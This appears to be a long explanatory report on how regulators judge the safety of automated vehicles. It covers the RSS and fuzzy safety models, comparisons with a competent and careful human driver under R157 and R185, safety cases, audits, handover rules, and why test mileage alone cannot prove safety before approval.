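where v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front and ρ is the reaction time. The first two terms are the distance that the car behind covers before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is accelerating at a. The third is its stopping distance if it brakes at b, the least braking it can count on. The last term subtracts the stopping distance of the car in front, which may brake as hard as B.

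With the values Mattas and colleagues used (ρ = 0.75 s, a = 3 m/s², b = B = 6 m/s²), two cars travelling at 30 m/s need a gap of 35 m. If the car in front might brake at 8 m/s², the gap grows to 54 m. A car can therefore follow RSS and still drive too close if its makers underestimated how hard other cars can brake. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) presents the adjustable values as an advantage, because each society can choose its own balance between safety and usefulness. But someone has to choose, and a company selling the car has a reason to prefer shorter gaps.

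The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, deals with these assumptions. An Intel engineer chaired the working group, but the standard doesn't require RSS. It lists what a safety model should assume about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake and how long its driver might take to react. It doesn't set the values, so a company that assumes braking of 6 m/s² and one that assumes 8 m/s² could both comply. An approval authority can still use the standard to ask a manufacturer for its assumptions and compare them with those of other manufacturers.

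### How the models compare with real drivers

Mattas and colleagues, who work at the Joint Research Centre and designed the fuzzy model, compared it with RSS and the two older parts of R157. From drone recordings of motorways near Cologne, they took the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which the TTC fell to 5 s or less. None of the real drivers crashed, so a good model of a careful driver shouldn't crash either. They also took 243,897 pairs of cars in neighbouring lanes where neither car left its lane. A good model should seldom brake in these cases.

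| Model | Crashes in 99 cut-ins | Times it braked in 243,897 uneventful cases |
|---|---|---|
| R157 cut-in formula, turned into a driver | 14 | 0 |
| Performance model 1 | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cases where the two older models crashed, the real drivers had never braked harder than 3 m/s². They had anticipated the cut-in and slowed down early, which neither model can do. The fuzzy model avoided every crash but braked in 6.5% of the uneventful cases. It usually braked gently, whereas RSS braked less often but much harder, which could surprise the driver behind.

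The result for performance model 1 may be a little too harsh. Mattas and colleagues describe this driver as waiting until the other car has moved a further 0.72 m sideways, while the 2023 text of R157 gives a waiting time of 0.4 s. The two are equal only if the other car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s, the fastest sideways speed they simulated, so in slower cut-ins their version would react later than the regulation's.

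The recordings also contained no crashes and showed mostly ordinary driving. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the two simulated drivers on more dangerous events. They reconstructed 38 cut-ins from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. Each time, the driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash. The researchers removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let each simulated driver take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

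Performance model 1 crashed in three of those 24. It braked in 34 of the 38 events, later than the real driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of 0.5 s across the 34. The three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly. A person would probably react faster to a car that swerves in, but the model's reaction time is always the same.

The fuzzy model didn't crash, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. On one occasion it braked for a car two lanes away. The regulation's path check helps explain this. With a gap of 90 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the Level 3 car needs about 10 s to pass the other car completely. A car 1.6 m to the side that drifts over at only 0.2 m/s would cover that distance in 8 s, before the pass is complete, so the model treats it as a threat.

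The sample was small and included only drivers who had avoided a crash, so a model could equal them at avoiding crashes but not beat them. This probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events originally selected were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was about average or slightly worse. A model of a careful driver should have outperformed them, so its late braking is a serious defect.

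Errors in the two models have opposite effects on approval. If the simulated driver crashes where real people don't, the authority excuses collisions that a system should have avoided. If the simulated driver brakes at every slight drift, it avoids some crashes that even a careful person would have had, and the authority may demand more than human performance. R157 lets manufacturers use either model for guidance and doesn't specify which to follow when their results differ. A manufacturer could choose the less demanding one but would still have to meet the cut-in formula.

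Waymo, the American robotaxi company, built a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict") whose reaction time varies. It starts to respond when events contradict its predictions, so it reacts sooner to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. This is close to the improvement that Olleja and colleagues recommend. In 2022, Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with an automated car in place of the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Waymo made both the software and the benchmark, so the comparison would be more convincing if someone else repeated it.

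### R185 sets no number

R185 covers city streets as well as motorways, and a few formulas can't describe everything a good driver does across both. It therefore sets no reaction time, braking force or crash rate for the competent and careful driver, though it keeps that driver as the minimum standard. Each manufacturer has to decide what the comparison with that driver means for its system and justify the decision to the authority.

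The drafters of the guidance discussed how a manufacturer could do this in 2026. On 31 May the UK proposed text, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that mentions two approaches. In a reference-driver approach, the manufacturer compares its system with a model like NIEON or with data from real drivers. In a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer would presumably list what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside parked cars in case a child runs out, and show that its system does the same.

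A later proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, calls the human driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and states that no single approach is presumed better. Manufacturers may combine approaches, but they must select and interpret any data on real drivers appropriately. This wording isn't final.

Comparing a system with a reference driver and checking it against a list of behaviours can reveal different faults. The comparison tests whether the system brakes in time once a child appears, but a system could pass through fast reactions alone while driving past parked cars at full speed. A list of behaviours would reveal that failure to slow down, but it wouldn't measure how many crashes the system avoids. A manufacturer that uses only one approach should therefore have to explain how it looked for the faults that the other would reveal.

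Without a number, approvals are harder to compare. One company might compare its robotaxi with a driver who reacts in 0.8 s and another with one who reacts in 1.5 s, and both could truthfully claim to match a careful human. But R157 shows the danger of fixing a number too early. Performance model 1 has been in the regulation since the beginning, and it still brakes later than ordinary drivers.

### What British and EU law require

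Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can count as self-driving. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for Britain's roads to be safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles.

British criminal law defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that standard to one incident after hearing what happened. An approval authority needs a more detailed version because it has to apply the standard in advance to millions of journeys.

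The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles define unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. The definition doesn't specify how carefully the manually driven vehicle is driven, but a manufacturer that sets its own safety target must consider accident statistics, the state of the art and, where available, data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles.

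| Text | What the system has to match | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| R157 | A competent and careful driver, in situations its formulas don't cover | Cut-in formula and two simulated drivers |
| R185 | A competent and careful driver | None |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Careful and competent drivers, with safer roads overall | None in the Act |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A manually driven vehicle in comparable use | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an indication |

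The European Commission suggests in a footnote that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, "could be considered" as a target for bringing automated vehicles to market. It bases the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it shows that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

Mattas and colleagues cite one fatal crash in about 3.4 million hours of human driving, so the EU target is roughly three times as strict. At exactly the target rate, about seven people a year would still die in crashes involving a fleet of 10,000 robotaxis that each run 20 hours a day.

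Counting deaths by the hour also favours slow vehicles. The target equals five deaths per billion kilometres at an average of 20 km/h, about the same as the Dutch average for all traffic, but one death per billion kilometres at 100 km/h on a motorway. A city shuttle could therefore meet the target while being no safer per kilometre than ordinary traffic. Passengers probably care more about the risk per trip than the risk per hour.

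*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the footnote unchanged but introduced a much stricter rule for automated valet parking. At speeds up to 30 km/h, a car that parks itself must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, including any that cut in or cross. The rule does not compare the car with a human driver or set a time-to-collision threshold. Such a strict rule is practical in a car park because the manufacturer can make the car go slowly enough to stop for almost anything.

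### An average driver or a careful one

The average driver is easier to measure than a careful one because crash statistics cover everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In the United States, about 30% of road deaths happen in crashes that involve a drunk driver. A system that only matched the average could therefore be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

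An early UN draft, quoted in 2020 slides by Ciuffo of the Joint Research Centre, called for performance "equal or safer" than a human driver's, or a "neutral or positive risk balance". It did not specify how good that driver had to be. R185 uses the stricter comparison with a competent and careful driver.

The best argument for the lower standard is that waiting leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled American road deaths under different policies. They found that allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would usually save more lives over the decades than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. This result depends on the cars improving after release and replacing average drivers. If robotaxis mainly replace buses or experienced taxi drivers, the average motorist is the wrong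 comparison, so the EU's reference to comparable services is useful.

A careful driver is a better minimum standard than an average one for a product that people buy or ride in without being able to judge how well it drives. But nobody collects crash statistics for careful drivers alone, so a company has to estimate their crash rate and may choose an estimate that favors its product. An authority could reduce this problem by also requiring a comparison with the average crash rate, as a check on the company's estimate.

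Other industries have set firmer targets. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* (Filip, Capua and colleagues, 2022) argues that self-driving cars need one widely accepted safety target before mass deployment, and derives one from practice in rail and aviation. A common target would make companies' claims easier to compare. But trains run on reserved tracks and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, while a robotaxi shares the street with cyclists and children, so a target that is realistic for a train may not be for a car.

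### Fewer deaths or fewer avoidable crashes

Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over a certain distance, and an automated fleet kills 40. In ten of those 40 cases, the car hit someone whom any attentive driver would have seen. The fleet easily passes a test of total risk because it has saved 60 lives, but those ten deaths make it fail a test based on preventable collisions, like R157's.

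Mattas and colleagues explain why regulators nevertheless use the second kind of test. Policymakers would like to set a total risk target, but a manufacturer can hardly prove that it has met one. To show that it met the EU's target rate, it would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A manufacturer can, however, design its system to avoid a list of collisions, and an authority can check the result. They acknowledge that passing such a test does little to predict how many accidents the system will have, since it may handle every cut-in perfectly and still fail in a situation that nobody listed.

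*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses the formula and two simulated drivers from R157, along with RSS, to show that changing how engineers describe a scenario can affect one system's results more than another's. A manufacturer could therefore get a better result by describing the same traffic differently.

A lower total can also hide a change in who gets hurt. If a fleet halved deaths among passengers but killed slightly more cyclists, the total might still fall. The EU's rules partly address this by barring the system from putting the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. In an unavoidable crash, the system also must not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

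The British approach of requiring both careful driving and safer roads overall seems the most sensible. The ten avoidable deaths in the example are evidence of a defect that the company could probably fix, and the 60 lives saved are a good reason to keep the fleet running while it does so. An authority should consider both numbers, because it might ban a fleet that saves lives if it looked only at avoidable crashes, and would have no reason to demand a repair if it looked only at the total.

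### National differences

The United States has roughly eight road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, compared with about five in the Netherlands. If each country used its own average driver as the standard, an American robotaxi could be more dangerous than a Dutch one and still pass. Using a careful driver as the standard reduces this difference, since the safety of sober, attentive drivers probably varies less between countries than that of drivers overall.

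What counts as careful driving depends partly on local rules and habits. In some cities, drivers routinely merge into gaps that would alarm people elsewhere. A robotaxi that braked hard whenever someone merged in front of it might cause a rear-end collision, while one that copied the local drivers would have less room to stop.

R157 leaves some requirements to national law. Above 60 km/h, the system has to keep the minimum following distance of the country it is in, and in the approval papers the manufacturer can declare which countries' traffic rules it assessed the system against. But the cut-in formula and the simulated drivers are the same everywhere. The regulation gives no sources for the values in performance model 1, according to Olleja and colleagues, who had to look for an explanation in a document from Japan's car industry association.

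The assumed human driver also changes with the purpose of the rule. When a driverless vehicle turns into a road, the EU's rules assume that an approaching driver needs 1.5 s to react and will brake at no more than 3 m/s². The driver in performance model 1 reacts in 1.15 s and brakes more than twice as hard. Both assumptions are reasonable, because a system that depends on another driver to brake shouldn't count on that driver reacting quickly.

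The draft guidance for R185 would have manufacturers explain how they accounted for national differences. These differences matter because countries that apply the regulation must accept each other's approvals. If a Dutch authority accepts a manufacturer's idea of a careful driver, cars approved on that basis may also drive in Japan, where the authorities will not have assessed whether that idea suits their roads.

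## What a manufacturer must show under the 2026 UN rules

R185 leaves each manufacturer to work out what a careful driver would do, so an application consists largely of the manufacturer's own reasoning and evidence. The regulation will probably be in force from the end of January 2027. If the robotaxi company then applies to the Dutch authority, RDW, the authority will audit how the company manages safety and assess its argument that the robotaxi is safe. RDW may also run its own tests before deciding.

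GTR 26 has the same technical requirements, and NHTSA published a draft of it for public comment in January 2026. GRVA revised both texts before the June vote, so the adopted wording may differ slightly from that draft. The last changes to R185 mostly concerned numbering and brackets, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), but they also affected the requirements for fallback and data recording.

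### Describing the system

The company first describes its system and the operational design domain. According to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), it must define the area, road types, weather, lighting, traffic density and situations that the system can handle. The robotaxi's domain might be mapped city-centre streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not snow.

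Every later claim must hold throughout this domain. If the company includes night driving, it needs evidence that the car detects pedestrians in the dark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, points out that companies already have a strong reason to define the domain precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to validate.

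### What the system has to do

The requirements cover nominal, critical and failure situations. Passing a parked van is a nominal situation. If a child runs out from behind the van, the situation becomes critical, and the car must avoid the child or at least reduce the force of the impact. If the front camera stops working as the car passes the van, that is a failure situation, and the car must stay safe using the parts that still work.

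Most of the requirements are qualitative. The wording in this table comes from the January draft, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation.

| Requirement | What the authority has to judge |
|---|---|
| Safety "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" | How well that driver would have done |
| "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" | Whether the car or someone else caused a collision |
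| "shall comply with traffic rules" | Whether the car obeyed a rule that calls for judgement, such as leaving enough room |
| After a collision, "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" | What the car should do if no police officer or firefighter comes |

None of these contains a speed, a distance or a failure rate, unlike the cut-in formula in R157. The carmakers called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars need time to stop. That objection is partly mistaken, because a robotaxi's driving doesn't cause a collision if a cyclist swerves into its path too late for any car to stop. The objection is stronger for a blocked sensor, since the car might then hit someone it should have seen.

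R185 also forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance clarifying that ordinary driving doesn't break this rule, even if other people have to adjust their speed (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A robotaxi may slow down for a traffic light or wait for a gap before turning. The guidance helps with easy cases, but an authority still has to decide how long a hesitant robotaxi may hold up a street.

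### Auditing the company

RDW audits the company's safety management system as well as the car. This system is the set of processes the company uses to find risks, make people responsible for them and correct its mistakes, from design until the last vehicle leaves service. The audit covers safety policy, risk management, training and control of suppliers. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, and whether that person is under pressure to meet the launch date.

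The company also has to monitor whether all this works. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs separates measurements of the cars from measurements of the management system. The robotaxi company might measure its cars by the number of near misses per 10,000 km, and its management system by the number of days it takes to deal with a hazard an employee reports.

Other guidance proposals from July 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would lower expectations. One would remove a statement that companies should actively develop their staff's competence through structured training, and refer instead to the existence and upkeep of training plans. Another would drop the word "effective" from the description of a company's communication channels and refer only to their existence. The drafters may have proposed these changes because guidance isn't supposed to create new duties. But a company can have a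 training plan without putting it into practice, as happened with some of Uber's safety rules before the Tempe crash.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft doesn't make clear what qualifications auditors need, how often they should return or whether one country's audit counts in another. AAMVA suggested that NHTSA consider periodic audits, since a company can change a lot after its first one.

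### Building a safety case

The safety case is the main part of the application, and Sidley calls it the draft's "center of gravity". It consists of claims about the system's safety, evidence for them, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Other industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

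A complete case for a robotaxi would probably contain hundreds of claims. A small part of one, with invented numbers, might look like this:

- Top claim: the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at crossings in its operational design domain.
- Sub-claim 1: when its sensors work properly, the car detects people at crossings and gives way to them. The evidence is 50,000 simulated crossings, 600 track runs with dummies and 400,000 km of city driving with a test driver, including rain and darkness.
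- Sub-claim 2: when a sensor stops working properly, the car notices and stops safely. The evidence is 500 track runs in which engineers disconnected a camera or a laser scanner, and the car stopped safely every time.

The argument is that the sensors either work properly or don't, so the two sub-claims cover both possibilities. Both sub-claims have to be true for the top claim to follow.

Suppose a reviewer objects to sub-claim 2 because the 500 runs don't show that the car would detect a dirty lens. When engineers unplug a camera, the computer receives a fault signal at once, but dirt builds up slowly and may produce no signal. The objection defeats the sub-claim, so the company can no longer rely on the top claim either, although this doesn't prove the robotaxi is dangerous. The company could repeat the runs with dirty lenses, or add software that checks whether the camera and the laser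 scanner agree.

The evidence from tests with unplugged cameras is also limited. After 500 runs without a failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the car fails to stop safely in less than 0.6% of such cases. If a camera fails once every 10,000 hours, a 0.6% rate would mean one failure to stop safely about every 1.7 million hours. The company would have to convince RDW that this is rare enough.

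UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should contain. Philip Koopman, who described the Level 2 loophole, was its main author. It covers subjects that older car standards treat lightly or leave out, such as machine learning, poor maintenance and people who behave oddly around a driverless car. Under each subject it lists points for the safety case to address, ranging from mandatory to optional. It also lists common mistakes so that a company can check its reasoning for them.

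Like ISO 21448, UL 4600 doesn't set a number of test kilometres or an acceptable crash rate. A company meets it by making a thorough safety case and having an independent assessor check it. The assessor can compare the case with UL 4600's list of subjects, which makes it harder for the company to leave out an awkward one unnoticed.

### Tests and the decision

RDW must also assess whether the company's simulations and other test methods are credible, and it can run confirmatory tests on a track or in traffic. A few dozen runs might reveal that the car brakes later than the company claimed, but they couldn't measure the rate of a failure that happens once in a million hours.

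Under the draft GTR 26, each country may choose whether to run confirmatory tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft didn't define the test scenarios precisely, and suggested that authorities could audit the manufacturer's own testing instead. But some uncertainty about the scenarios is useful, because a company that knew exactly what they were could tune its car to pass them. An audit of the company's records also wouldn't show how the car behaves in a situation the company hadn't thought of.

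If RDW is satisfied, it grants the approval, and other countries that apply R185 have to accept it. The regulation also sets competence requirements for approval authorities. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's delegate explained in January 2026 that these requirements apply only to the authority granting an approval, not to authorities that only receive approvals from abroad.

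The carmakers wrote that "no jurisdiction currently possesses the technical capacity" to assess safety cases in such depth. That is probably too pessimistic. European authorities already have to assess similar evidence under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, though they have had little practice. The carmakers also pointed out that the draft sets no deadline for decisions and no appeals procedure. In countries with type approval, a company can usually challenge a refusal under national law, though a court may be reluctant to overrule an engineering judgement.

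### Handing over to a person

The maker of a Level 3 car must show that the car can return control safely. Under the January draft, the system must check that the fallback user is "awake" and "correctly seated" before it starts a handover. The carmakers supported the principle but wanted definitions. They took "correctly seated" to mean not reclining or too far from the controls. They also warned that driver-monitoring cameras can work poorly in dim light or when the driver wears glasses, and that some American states restrict the use of biometric data.

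The October 2026 proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would strengthen the warnings and make the handover gradual, among other changes. Suppose the Level 3 car is doing 100 km/h on a motorway while its user watches a film, and roadworks outside its domain begin 2 km ahead.

1. The car may tell the user early that they will soon have to drive. This notice wouldn't count as the start of the handover, so the film could continue.
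2. When the handover starts, the film stops, but music and navigation could continue, because drivers may use them anyway. If the user has to respond immediately, the warning must include something they can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
3. The car checks whether the user is "suitably engaged". The adopted text relies partly on contact with the steering wheel. The proposals would instead require the user to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately. The user could look at any area relevant to driving, such as the mirrors, and not just at one.
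4. If the car starts to move unsafely while the user is taking over, it may increase its own control again.
5. If the user still isn't ready when time runs out, the car ends the handover, explains why and falls back to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had asked to drive and then changed their mind, the car could simply carry on driving.

The change to the third step seems sensible, because someone can rest a hand on the wheel while still looking at a phone. The procedure depends on the time available. Under R157, a car ordinarily waits at least ten seconds after its request before it begins to stop, and at 100 km/h it covers about 280 m in that time. If a tyre bursts or an obstacle appears, there may be much less time.

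Another proposal therefore concerns sudden problems. If there is too little time for a safe handover, the Level 3 car would have to perform the fallback itself. This is probably the most important change, since it would stop a manufacturer from relying on an unprepared person for safety. It also makes the manufacturer's job harder, because the car has to stop safely just when something has gone wrong.

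### Where the car stops

A mitigated risk condition still carries some risk. A separate Canadian proposal gives the examples of a car stopping in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. It would require the system to select one of these conditions as well as try to reach it. A car that stops in its lane just past a bend may be working as designed and still be hit from behind. In July 2026 the drafters of the guidance agreed to postpone the question of what follows when a car's choice of stopping place may have contributed to a crash.

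Sometimes the car should stay where it has stopped rather than move to a better place. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The requirement to remain stationary after a collision would forbid pulling over like this. The carmakers' concern that help may take a long time to arrive in some places is also reasonable, because a car left across a railway line or a fast road is dangerous too.

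The UK has listed further questions about these stops, including when a feature may be switched back on and what the system must still do after the car stops. The answers matter most for robotaxis, because their passengers may be unable to drive the car away.

### Arguments or fixed tests

The drafters chose audits and safety cases over fixed tests with a pass mark. A fixed test is easy to apply and gives every company the same task, but no list of scenarios can represent a whole city. A safety case can address the specifics of one system and the streets where it drives, but its quality depends on the people who write and check it.

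NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited opinions on the draft's technical merit, its fit with American standards and its effect on innovation. The main groups that replied all supported safety cases in some form, but disagreed about who should check them.

Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, called the comparison with a human driver a sound general concept but said it was insufficient without objective criteria. It warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It wanted NHTSA to evaluate the cases itself, require outside experts to do so, or find another equally effective check.

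AAMVA, whose members register vehicles and license drivers, went further. It wanted companies to submit safety case data for approval in advance, with third-party review, public summaries and regular updates based on how the cars perform. It also praised the draft for regulating what a system achieves rather than which sensors it uses.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation urged the United States to vote for GTR 26 but opposed review before sale. It argued that such a review amounts to type approval, which NHTSA lacks the legal power and staff to carry out. It preferred a rule requiring companies to keep documents that NHTSA could inspect, and wanted the agency to put most of its effort into vehicles already on the road. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), which also represents software developers, likewise wanted the safety case provisions to fit the American system.

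The carmakers complained that the draft was both too vague and too prescriptive. It can be both because it has detailed requirements for a company's process, down to the qualifications of people who work on simulations, but much looser ones for the result. The draft doesn't define how many scenarios are "sufficient", so a company can't be sure when it has tested enough.

Their solution is less convincing. They wanted NHTSA to drop the competent and careful driver standard for now, because nobody can measure it, and rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. But "unreasonable" is no easier to measure. Consumer Reports notes that American authorities mostly decide what counts as an unreasonable risk when they investigate defects and breaches of standards. That can work after crashes have happened, but it does little to help a company decide whether its first robotaxi is ready.

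Good evidence supports the worry about paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record of flying was safe anyway. The review also criticised the company that served as the project's independent adviser. Independent review is therefore worth having, but the reviewer needs enough time, expertise and freedom to reject the case.

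The draft requires an independent review of the safety case. The carmakers asked whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer in a separate department, as ISO 26262 allows for some reviews. An employee may know the system better than any outsider and already has access to trade secrets, but may also find it harder to delay a launch. For a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, a review from outside the company seems worth the extra cost, and the authority's own assessment under R185 partly provides one.

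The carmakers also feared that their safety cases would be used against them in court. In American lawsuits, the injured person's lawyers have wide access to a company's documents, and a good safety case records doubts and known weaknesses. If those records lead to large damages, engineers may write down fewer doubts and weaknesses. But the protection the carmakers requested could also keep an injured pedestrian from learning that the company knew about the fault.

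A regulation could use both methods. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 79% of American adults at least somewhat supported a "vision test" to check that automated cars detect people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test might require a car to detect a child-sized dummy at a set distance in the dark. Every authority could apply the test in the same way, and a company couldn't overturn a failing result by argument, though passing wouldn't show that the car was safe overall.

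### Requirements without a matching assessment

After the vote, the UK found a more basic problem when it compared R185's requirements for systems and manufacturers with the section that tells authorities how to assess them. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, it reported that some requirements have no specific assessment, some assessments have no corresponding requirement, and the two sections sometimes use different wording for what seems to be the same thing.

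A manufacturer must still meet a requirement that has no assessment of its own. The authority has no instructions for checking it, so one country might demand a track test while another accepts a written explanation. An assessment without a requirement is worse for the manufacturer, which might fail a check on something the rules never required. The UK listed several solutions, from aligning the requirements and assessments to removing the assessment section. Removing it would end the contradictions but leave authorities with even less shared guidance.

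### The second phase

The group revising the regulations is due to hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda includes safety cases, user safety, and the mismatch between requirements and assessments. The group's work list also includes whether countries should recognise each other's audits of safety management systems, which is one of the carmakers' questions.

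If a software company supplies the same driving system to several carmakers, each carmaker would need RDW to assess much of the same evidence. The UK and its approval authority, the VCA, have suggested letting the supplier get a separate approval for the system, as makers of lights and tyres already can. This would avoid repeated work, but a driving system is harder to separate from the car than a headlight is. The car's stopping distance depends on the carmaker's brakes, and after a crash each company might blame the other.

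The UK has also raised the subject of remote workers, suggesting that the group first agree on definitions and then consider what a robotaxi must do if the remote help it relies on is unavailable, for example because the mobile network has failed. Japan wants the group to consider systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because their decisions are hard to explain in a safety case.

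The group expects to deliver its first drafts by January 2028 and the last by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. R185 will have taken about a year to go from GRVA's agreement to entry into force. At the same pace, the last changes would take effect around January 2030. Companies that apply for approval in 2027 will have to work with the first version.

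## Testing, simulation and learned driving models

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests. The simplest test is to drive the car on public roads and count the crashes, but deaths are too rare for this to work before approval. Manufacturers therefore also use simulators and test tracks, where they can choose the situations the car meets. The authority then has to judge whether they chose the right situations and whether the simulator is realistic. Both judgements are harder when a single trained network does all the driving.

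### Why test driving can't prove safety before approval

Suppose the robotaxi company wants to show by driving alone that its cars cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the European Commission's indicative figure. The calculation works as it did for false braking. At a constant rate of λ deaths per hour, the chance of driving T hours without one is e^(−λT), and 95% confidence requires this chance to be no more than 5%:

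e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night would need about 34 years to drive 30 million hours. Even a robotaxi twice as safe as the target would probably fail the test, with a 78% chance of at least one death in those hours. After one death, the company would need about 47 million hours in total to show that the robotaxi meets the target.

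Kalra and Paddock made the argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about one road death per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. Showing that a car is slightly safer than a human driver takes especially long, because the company has to tell two similar rates apart.

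Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, defended this reasoning in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He noted that the reasoning applies when mileage is the only evidence, and that it assumes neither the car nor its use changes. If the company moves to a hillier city, it can't simply add the new miles to the old total.

Large fleets can collect the hours after approval. Ten thousand robotaxis running 20 hours a day would reach 30 million hours in 150 days, but they would expose the public to the risk in the meantime.

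A company can learn faster from less serious events. American roads had 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a lower injury rate. Near misses are even more common. In October 2026 the European Commission reported a test of simple warning measures, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The test used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures are useful, but they were tested on human drivers, and an automated car might keep a safe distance from other vehicles yet fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

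### Combining simulation, track and road tests

R185 uses three kinds of test: simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. For example, to test how a vehicle responds to a child running out from behind a parked van, a company can simulate thousands of versions overnight, changing the child's speed and the van's position, without endangering anyone. On a track, it can run a few dozen versions with a dummy, but with real brakes and sensors. It can't stage the event on real roads, but driving there may reveal something its engineers hadn't thought of, such as a child hidden behind a reflective shop window.

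According to guidance from the University of York, some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. Simulation can show that the system copes with known triggering conditions, but it is weaker evidence about unknown ones.

Under R185, the authority assesses whether the three kinds of test together cover enough situations, according to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Road driving is one of the three, but the manufacturer can't rely on a large mileage without explaining which conditions it included. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in claiming that "miles driven is not evidence".

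*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to estimate the remaining risk from test results. A company can simulate each kind of scenario many times and weight the results by how often that scenario occurs. If one kind of cut-in happens once every 100 hours and the car crashes in one of every 100,000 simulations, these cut-ins add 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour. If they actually happen ten times as often, the risk from them is ten times as high, however good the simulator is.

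The company can also replay recordings of its test drives with new software in control. The traffic is real, but the people in the recording can't react if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did.

Another method is to split a rare failure into more common ones. Suppose the robotaxi hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss the person. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss a pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. The company can test each sensor on about 30,000 pedestrians instead of testing the whole car on 300 million. But fog can blind both sensors at once. If the scanner fails in even 1% of the cases where the camera fails, both will miss one pedestrian in a million, 100 times as many as if the misses were independent.

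### Choosing the scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (2022), known as ISO 34502, gives engineers a method for choosing test scenarios on motorways and similar roads. They consider what could go wrong with the car's perception, the surrounding traffic and the control of the vehicle, for example in a strong crosswind. For traffic, the standard combines road layouts with the movements of the automated car and other vehicles to produce 24 basic scenario types, including the cut-in.

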